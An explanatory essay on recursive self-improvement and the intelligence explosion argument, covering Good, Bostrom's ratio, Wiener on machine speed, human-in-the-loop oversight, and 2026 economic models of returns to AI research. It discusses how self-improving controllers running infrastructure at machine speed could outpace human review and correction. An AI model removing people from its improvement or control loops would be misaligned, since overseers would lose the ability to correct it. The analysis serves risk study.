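# Recursive self-improvement and the control of critical infrastructure at machine speed

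## Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion argument

In recursive self-improvement, AI improves the making of AI, and each improved system makes the next improvement easier or faster. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the basic case, in which an AI system designs and creates a better AI system, which then does the same. If this process keeps AI progress accelerating for some time, the result is an intelligence explosion. Both ideas are decades old, but they were abstract until recently because no machine could do a useful share of the work. Today's systems write programs, do mathematics and stay on task for long periods. AI companies have begun to pursue self-improvement as an engineering goal, though many of the people involved doubt whether they should.

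Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure endangers a society, such as power grids, water supply, transport, finance and data networks. Controllers run much of it. These are devices or programs that read measurements from a physical system and set its switches, valves or power levels. An older worry is that some controllers work at machine speed, meaning their decisions take effect before a person could review them.

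Worries about recursive self-improvement and about machine speed often appear together, but they rest on separate arguments, so one could be sound even if the other is not. The statistician I. J. Good made the argument about self-improvement in 1965, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener made the one about speed in 1960.

### Good's argument

Good worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The paper is famous for a three-sentence passage, but most of it is about how brains represent and recall meaning, since Good thought that designers would need to understand more about human thought before they could build the machine.

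1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. (Unstated.) Each design step leaves the next no harder than the gain in ability can cover.
5. Therefore a run of ever better machines follows, an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence falls far behind.

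Step 3 requires another premise. Premises 1 and 2 imply only that the machine designs better than people do. To conclude that it can design a machine better than itself, one has to add that people designed the first machine, so a more skilled designer should be able to produce a better one. That is plausible for a single step, but an explosion requires many. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but the first has already made the easy improvements.

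A hypothetical example shows why the argument needs premise 4. Suppose the first machine needs ten months to design its successor, and each successor is 50 percent more able as a designer. If each design problem is 20 percent harder than the last, the following steps take 8 months, then 6.4, then about 5, and progress accelerates. If each problem is twice as hard as the last, the steps take about 13 months, then 18, then 24. Machines design better machines without human help in both cases, but only the first case is an intelligence explosion.

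Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument for premise 4 in the passage. Reasoning alone probably can't settle that premise, because it depends on how fast AI research gets harder as the field advances.

Good was also less gloomy about the prospect than many who cite him. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Quotations often stop where he calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make, but a fuller extract on Bookmate includes his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good therefore raised the control problem in his original argument, though he did not solve it in that passage.

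Premise 4 is easy to overlook, as a popular illustration of Good's idea shows. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* points to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times, without studying human games. Within days it surpassed earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. The feedback is real, since the program faces a stronger opponent as it improves. But Good's argument is about design, and AlphaGo Zero did not get better at designing programs that learn Go.

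### Seed AI and Bostrom's ratio

Good's argument starts from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, started instead from a "seed AI" in his work of 2001 and 2007. He defined recursive self-improvement as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on some task. AlphaGo Zero does not meet this definition because it got better at Go without getting better at improving itself. Unlike Good's argument, the definition does not require the first system to surpass people at everything. A narrow system would qualify if its one strength were improving itself and that strength grew with use.

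The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest version of recursive self-improvement. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after formally proving that the change is beneficial. That condition makes the machine safe to reason about. It also makes the machine very hard to build, because proofs are seldom available for useful changes to a complicated program.

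Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the argument in the form of a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort put into improving a system, either by its makers or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement requires. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which the system supplies most of it. Beyond that point, every gain in the system's ability also increases optimization power.

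The ratio makes Good's unstated premise explicit. For the rate to keep rising, optimization power has to grow faster than recalcitrance. Readers who expect an explosion and readers who expect a fizzle can use the ratio to identify exactly where they differ, but they can't use it to settle the disagreement, because neither quantity has a unit or a method of measurement. Later economic models are attempts to replace the ratio with something that can be estimated.

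### Five claims under one name

Much of the current argument about self-improvement is between people who use the term for different claims, of which there are at least five.

In the mildest form of recursive self-improvement, a system corrects its own output. For example, a chatbot rereads its draft and fixes an arithmetic error, which improves that answer but not later ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by what the system improves and who checks the result. It classifies this kind of correction as bounded self-refinement, which means improvement against a fixed, external evaluator such as a set of software tests or a proof checker. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the papers are about the bounded kind. Even that has limits. The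 survey describes an influential earlier finding that language models without outside feedback largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

A more ambitious claim is that a loop can leave the model unchanged and improve the harness around it. The harness is the instructions, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots, notes that software researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for such loops. In one example, an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps only the changes that hold up on tests set aside to check them. The gain persists in this case, but that doesn't show whether it makes the next gain easier.

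Another claim is that AI speeds up AI research. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026) that people routinely use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Faster research can still progress at a steady rate. If a coding assistant doubles the pace of a laboratory's work and later versions add nothing further, the laboratory stays at twice its old pace and does not keep accelerating.

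A stronger claim is that AI builds its successor without people. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term this way; Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) quotes its definition as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". By that standard nobody has it yet. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in October 2025 that the field was at the stage of AI that improves "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". He has since put the chance of a system able to create its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*

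The last claim, which Good's argument depends on, is that progress keeps accelerating. This does not follow from the claim about autonomous successors. A laboratory could hand over the whole job to its models and find that each generation takes longer than the last, as in the second set of invented numbers above. A mixed team of researchers and agents could also accelerate for years if the agents' share of the work kept growing and the human share did not delay the rest. The Hindustan Times article does not separate the two claims. It describes a closed loop in which version one produces version two and version two produces version three, and adds that the improvements grow with each round. A paragraph later, it concedes that such a system would probably face speed limits at first.

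Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran into the same confusion while co-writing a paper on the economics of self-improvement. They report in an informal note, which does not speak for METR as a whole, that everyone uses the term to mean feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve, but that people differ on which feedback counts. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, where the growth rate itself rises. Marina Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic, reserve it for fully autonomous growth. Three people could therefore say confidently that recursive self-improvement has begun, has not begun, and may never begin, without disagreeing about any facts.

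The METR researchers responded by dropping the term for technical purposes. They ask instead how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for what they call "self-sustaining acceleration". They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A less drastic remedy is to keep the term but apply it only to improvement that is recursive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly defines this as improvement in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Evidence that AI is doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

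### A scale for handing over the work

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, proposes a five-level scale of autonomy in AI self-improvement. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a system at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the next level, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At higher levels, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At the top level, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. To qualify for the scale at all, a system must make improvements that outlast the task that prompted them and that successor systems inherit. This condition excludes self-correcting chatbots.

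Other researchers have already used such a scale to make modest claims. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* credits a five-level scale with the same end points to Duan and colleagues, places its own robot-skill loop on the first three levels, and expressly does not claim the fifth. It also calls a gain self-improvement only where there is a control version to compare it with, which is good practice because a system can improve for reasons unrelated to its own efforts.

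The preprint has not gone through peer review, and its reception was mixed. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that programs which refine their performance through feedback are decades old, and that the idea of AIs "magically" generating better AIs is nonsense. In his view, a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. This is an engineering objection to premise 4, since it implies that some steps in the cycle will not speed up when the software does. Those slow steps may set the pace of the cycle, but the objection does not show that they would stop it.

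In the same article, Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, said that the preprint describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that people built. This could make it hard to recognise the moment and act on it.

The levels describe who decides what in the work of improvement, not how fast improvement happens. A system at the fifth level might improve its methods only a little each year. The scale therefore helps in assessing the claim about autonomy but not the claim about acceleration.

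### What is the "self"?

Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), published in November, raises a more basic objection to the term by asking what the "self" is. He attributes recent gains to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that strengthens whatever patterns of text lead to answers a program can check as right or wrong. The method suits code and mathematics, but he argues that gains there do not show that models are advancing in the other abilities that improving AI requires. A fully closed loop that cannot be redirected may also behave like a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. A loop needs varied input to amplify anything useful, but the agents in a swarm are copies from the same training, so they tend to converge on the same tasks.

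For evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026, which Kirgis and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers, withheld the papers, and asked the human authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not take in feedback well or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. The experiment is informative about the agents of that summer, but it is weak evidence of a lasting limit because it consisted of only two case studies.

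A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the "self" in recursive self-improvement is structural and has no deeper philosophical meaning. The process refers back to itself, and could equally be called "recursive auto-improvement". This answers part of the objection, because no single program has to inspect its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point explicitly and describes an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware that improves as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* also allows for improvement through better data or division of labour among many agents, as well as through changes to the system's own design.

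If the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is the whole arrangement, including staff and hardware, then any AI company whose products help its engineers is improving itself, and the phrase loses most of its meaning. To make it meaningful again, writers must say where people are involved and what they still do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this and requires writers to specify how much humans are involved and where.

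The other part of Salvaggio's objection, that something in the loop has to decide what counts as better, still applies under the new definition. He quotes Chen and colleagues, who write that every improvement loop is "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Their survey supports him to the extent that self-improvement has been strongest where the signal is strongest, as with formal proof checkers, and weakest where a model assesses itself. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, raised the same difficulty in his interview with the Harvard Gazette. If each new AI also has to refine the definition of "better", he suggested, its descendants a few generations on might be quite unlike anything their makers had in mind. Zittrain thinks this also shows how hard it is to get the process going.

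### Wiener's argument about speed

The question of what counts as better had already come up in 1960, in a lecture by Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), printed in the journal *Science*, argues against the comforting belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. The argument doesn't depend on self-improvement or a superhuman machine.

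Wiener's first piece of evidence was a program that played checkers. It adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board based on past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that even if people can eventually understand any machine they build, they may not be able to do so in less time than the machine takes to act. Their criticism of the machine may then come long after it could have made a difference.

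Wiener also argued that an off switch is not enough to stop a machine. People act on feedback, and without timely information about how things are going, an operator does not know when to use the switch. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles fall because they can no longer sense the position of their bodies.

Several of his examples are familiar. A driver senses danger and brakes, but the car has already hit the wall. In the fable, the sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and would have drowned while searching his master's library for the spell to stop it. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

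Nothing in the bottle factory is fast by a computer's standards, and six months is plenty of time to shut it down. The owner is ruined because bottles pile up before he learns there is a problem. What matters is how quickly harm builds up compared with how quickly someone can notice, understand and respond. Wiener makes the same point when he observes that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever of them is faster.

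Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that they cannot interfere before it finishes, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In the factory example, maximum output was an imitation of what the owner wanted. Wiener's more serious example was a learning machine trained on war games, which might win on points at the cost of national survival.

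That condition holds only when an action is both fast and irreversible. People can still correct a fast action that is reversible, such as a mistaken bank transfer that the bank can recall. The conclusion also omits a remedy. Engineers can surround a controller with a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits that separate equipment or code enforces and the controller cannot exceed. A household fuse works this way, cutting the current faster than any person could, regardless of the appliance's purpose. The designer then needs to give the controller a correct purpose only for what happens inside the limits. The designer must still set the limits correctly, which is easier for a voltage than for the fair distribution of scarce fuel.

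### People in the loop and on the loop

Engineers and regulators use two standard phrases for the human role in such systems. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action, as when a phone drafts a reply to a text message and waits for its owner to press "send". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when cruise control holds a car's speed and the driver watches the road with a foot near the brake.

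Wiener's argument applies differently to a person in the loop and a person on the loop. A person in the loop is never too slow to prevent an action, because nothing happens until they approve it. But waiting for approval adds delay, and the person may be tempted to approve everything unread. A person on the loop adds no delay, but can prevent an action only if there is time to notice it and intervene. At machine speed there is no time to stop any single action, so the person can only stop the ones that would have followed.

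Chen and colleagues apply the same phrases to a different loop, the one in which a system improves. A human in the loop reviews each change. A human on the loop lets an automatic signal judge the changes, then audits the outcome and decides what goes into service. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Most of the research they surveyed uses a human on the loop.

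The operating loop and the improvement loop are independent, so it is useful to ask about each separately. A power company might let a controller throw switches in milliseconds but still require engineers to approve every software update, which keeps people out of the operating loop but in the improvement loop. Conversely, a laboratory might let agents rewrite their own research code overnight but have someone examine everything they produce before it affects the outside world.

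### Self-improving systems at machine speed

The proposal to let self-improving AI systems run critical infrastructure at machine speed joins Good's subject to Wiener's, and it takes people out of both the improvement loop and the control loop. A self-changing controller, which alters its own code or learned parameters while in service, would balance a power grid or direct goods through a supply chain. It would act before anyone could review the action, then revise itself based on the results.

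A self-improving controller that acts at machine speed is attractive because faults can spread faster than operators can respond, and a controller that keeps learning might cope with conditions its makers never foresaw. But its speed leaves operators no time to judge an action, and its changes to itself make their knowledge of it out of date, since a test describes only the version that was tested. If improvements also come faster and faster, as Good expected, the engineers who audit new versions will fall behind as well.

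Two claims therefore need testing against actual cases. The first is that AI systems can sustain their own improvement well enough for anyone to face this choice. The second is that people would be less able to intervene in infrastructure run by such systems than they already are in infrastructure run by equally fast automation that never changes itself.

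## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it slows down

Good's argument works only if each gain in ability is enough to overcome the extra difficulty of the next improvement, and Bostrom's ratio gave no way to measure whether it is. Economists who study AI have since framed the question in terms of the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes that software four times as efficient.

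The simplest case to analyse is a software-only loop, in which AI improves itself only through better algorithms and code, on a fixed stock of computer chips. Such a loop could run much faster than one that includes hardware, because it would not have to wait for anyone to design chips or build factories. Its improvements raise software efficiency, which is the amount of useful work an AI system does per unit of compute (the computing power that companies use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas).

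### The condition for acceleration

Write E for software efficiency and H for cumulative research effort. With suitable units, the definition of r gives

E = H^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per unit of time is proportional to E.

To double E, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it. But twice as many AI researchers are now supplying that effort, which halves the time. Putting these together,

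time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the second doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort from twice the workforce, so it takes 0.89 times as long. The first three doublings take about 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months. With r = 0.7, the second doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort, and the first three take about 12, 16 and 22 months. At r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

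Even a loop that is slowing down can produce large gains. At r = 0.7, software becomes eight times as efficient in a little over four years.

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes a constant fraction less time than the one before, so the model, taken literally, fits infinitely many doublings into about 110 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Researchers who use such equations expect them to fit for a while and then fail, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish only until the food runs out.

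The model is heavily simplified. In it, AI does all the research, although people still do much of it today, and research needs no experiments. Gains also take effect immediately, although training a new AI system takes months. Finally, r stays constant from the first improvement to the thousandth.

E does not measure intelligence either. The loop produces more and more AI researchers per chip, each as able as the last. Ord says this would be better described as a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

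### What past research suggests about r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. If both triple every year, r is 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published one of the best-known estimates of r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought. They compared rates of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers in the field. They found that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1.

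*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range as 1 to 4 and compares it with earlier and later estimates, including Tadepalli's own. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision, Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
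|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI and computer science | Range only | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

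Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. At the chess value of 0.83, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, while at the language-model value of 1.89, each takes about 28 percent less time.

Some of these figures may also be too high for a software-only loop. AI companies hired more researchers over the period, but they also bought far more compute for experiments. An estimate that measures effort by headcount credits researchers with gains that may have needed the extra compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting staff and compute by what companies spend on each, but the companies do not publish the split.

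Software progress may also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the first, largest stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Many improvements may therefore help only when a company trains bigger models. If so, better software could achieve less on a fixed stock of chips than past progress suggests. In an extreme version of this theoretical model, capability stops rising once compute stops growing.

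### When part of the work stays slow

A bottleneck is an input or step that does not speed up and so limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 10 of which go to a step that AI cannot accelerate. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, about five times faster than before. If AI does the rest a hundred times faster, the project takes just under 11 days. Even if the other 90 days shrank to nothing, the project would still take 10 days, so the total speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

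The maximum speedup rises if the slow part shrinks. Automating half of the remaining 10 days raises it from tenfold to twentyfold. A bottleneck therefore stops acceleration only if AI fails to shorten it quickly enough. Training runs are an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck, since the longest now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Companies can avoid some of that wait by improving an existing model after its main training, but nobody knows how much improvement this can yield.

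Compute for experiments is harder to analyse because laboratories can substitute thinking for it. Researchers with few chips can choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, based on how much buyers change the mix of the two when their relative price changes. If compute becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to labour and laboratories then use 5 percent less compute per researcher, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity of zero means the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as lorries and drivers do.

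Once AI labour becomes plentiful, research output depends heavily on whether the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above or below 1. Suppose a laboratory where the two carry equal weight gets a hundred times as much labour but no more compute. In the standard formula, its research output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, output does not quite double, and adding more labour can never take it past double.

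Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity for AI research from changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Their results range from fixed proportions to easy substitution, depending on how they count compute. In one specification, an hour of chip time counts the same however large the company's models are. AI companies bought much more compute as it became cheaper relative to labour, so the two look like substitutes. In the other, experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs to be informative. A company with ten times the chips and ten times larger training runs can then run no more useful experiments than before. Most of the apparent growth in research compute disappears, and the two inputs look like complements.

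The disagreement is therefore about how AI research works, and better statistics on the same data would not resolve it. Chan and colleagues conclude from the second specification that a software-only explosion is not possible if experiments must grow with the frontier, but they add that nobody knows whether experiments must. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, though researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success. Forethought points out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so software progress would loosen the compute limit. That reply is much weaker if only experiments near the frontier are worth running.

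### What the 2026 models add

Several papers published in 2026 drop one or more of the simple model's assumptions. Tadepalli drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Under the standard equations, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the field's leading scientist. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

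An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI can do huge quantities of the tasks it already does, but progress is held up by the tasks that still need people. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows. Each requirement has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

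On his central estimates, efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4, which gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency. His r for capability is 3.45. He repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Both requirements held in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not.

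Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His model also excludes the compute needed for experiments and training, which is the obstacle on which Whitfill and Wu's two specifications give different results. The comfortable figure for capability depends on the trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. It also assumes that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. This assumption could easily fail if the last human tasks are difficult for reasons other than length.

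Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. They multiply three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per gain in capability × extra capability per gain in efficiency

Progress accelerates without more people or chips if the product of two numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, and the percentage by which research productivity rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. One analysis takes the returns to research to be 1, because efficiency and research inputs have each been roughly tripling every year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to that score, so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for progress to accelerate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7,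 so by this measure Anthropic would have needed a 15 percent gain in research productivity from that upgrade.

The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded, while reaching the threshold would have required at least a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period. But 9 percent is an average, and they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so the latest point may add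 more than the earlier ones.

Their model also allows for acceleration that soon runs out. AI may speed up one part of the software while another part stays as it was, and the unchanged part then limits the overall speed. Some improvements also have little room to continue. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum possible speed can at most double in speed.

Ord argues that how fast an accelerating loop could go depends on its generation time, the time it takes for one improvement to produce the next. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of their own computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the third takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord shows that this result depends on the intervals shrinking toward zero. If every trip around the loop takes some minimum time,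 only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and growth stays finite however much each trip adds.

A minimum cycle time seems very likely, since even a very capable AI must wait for training runs and experiments to finish. A laboratory that gains 10 percent per cycle improves about threefold a year with monthly cycles and about 140-fold with weekly ones. If it can't shorten the cycle below a week, its acceleration ends there. Ord thinks it plausible that growth will start at a human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the cycle, continue steadily at a much higher rate, and finally plateau. He does not find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would put a decade of progress into each year.

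In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar limit with a number modelled on the one epidemiologists use for infections. He multiplies the boost that a small gain in AI ability gives to later research by the share of that boost that survives testing, review and deployment, then divides by how much harder the gain makes further progress. If the boost is 3 percent, two thirds of it survives, and further progress becomes 1.5 percent harder, the result is 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3. Because this is above 1, small gains grow from one cycle to the next.

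More money or staff would speed up this laboratory's work without changing the number in his basic model. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop sustains itself. A loop can also cross the threshold before anyone notices it speeding up, and it can fall back below the threshold as ideas run out.

Burtsev also shows that laboratories can cross the threshold together even when none could alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's published results, shared tools and departing staff. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1. He derives this from theory and does not estimate the numbers for real companies.

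*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, extends the loop to the whole economy. Research in one sector makes other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if automation spreads fast enough. The loop extends beyond software because higher output can also fund more chips and eventually robots and factories. Ord's argument applies to the infinite endpoint, so the six-year figure is better read as a sign of strong acceleration in the model than as a date.

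### Where the models agree, and what would decide between them

All of these models have a threshold at which the feedback exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, although Ord adds a stricter condition for growth to become infinite. Full automation is not enough to cross the threshold. The estimates based on data fall close to it. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, and Tadepalli puts the returns for efficiency at 1.07. Their headline conclusions sound different mainly because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI raises research productivity enough, while Tadepalli asks what happens if recent trends in automation continue.

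This agreement is not independent confirmation, because many of the studies use the same few records of software progress and many of the authors worked on more than one study. Basil Halperin, for example, worked on both the economy-wide model and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

The most useful thing to measure would be how fast software efficiency is improving inside the leading laboratories. Tadepalli finds that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24 percent for all his other inputs together. An explosion never occurs in the 20 percent of his draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest 20 percent.

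Published estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. If research effort triples each year, r is 1, 1.14 or 2.1, respectively. An r of 1 implies steady growth, while an r of 2.1 implies that each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the last.

Even a precise rate would not separate the contribution of researchers from that of compute. To separate them, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly varied amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so with AI agents in place of human staff. It would directly test which of Whitfill and Wu's specifications is closer to the truth. Ord cautions that a loop that speeds up over one range of ability may slow down over the next, so no local measurement can prove or rule out an explosion.

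### Objections from diminishing returns and from the environment

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns to research make sustained acceleration unlikely. There is good evidence that such returns are common. Chan and colleagues cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. AI laboratories have also used up some easy, one-time gains, such as removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

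The standard reply is that r already includes diminishing returns. In the example with r = 1.2, each doubling is harder than the last, but the loop still accelerates because its workforce grows faster than the difficulty. This distinguishes AI research from farming, where a better crop does not supply more plant breeders. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that at full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand an AI workforce that much in months or years.

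This shows that diminishing returns won't necessarily slow the loop, but they still could, because the argument holds only while r stays above 1. The historical estimates barely settle whether r was above 1 in the past, and they cover a far smaller range of improvement than an intelligence explosion would.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that intelligence depends on the environment in which a mind learns and acts, so a better design alone cannot raise ability without limit. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) includes him among the critics who see fundamental constraints on recursive improvement. Recent progress gives his view some support. AI has gained most in mathematics and coding, where a computer can quickly check an answer, and Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more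 on slow and costly feedback from the real world.

They reply that AI research itself belongs with the easy cases, because an agent can change training code, run it and check whether the result is better, all inside a data center. This is a good reason to think the environment will not stop a loop from starting, but a weaker reason to expect the gains to spread. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes far better at optimising algorithms without a matching improvement in most other economically valuable work. Ord likewise notes that unlimited efficiency might leave a system weak at tasks where no program can score its answers. Running a power grid may be such a task, because operators can't cause blackouts just so a controller can learn from them.

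### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading AI companies, universities, other technology firms and nonprofits. They published the results in March 2026. Twenty of the researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first assists programmers, then takes over parts of research, and finally does research by itself.

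After that point, their predictions diverged. Academic researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see more of the latest systems but also have more reason to believe in them. Participants also disagreed about when any of this would happen.

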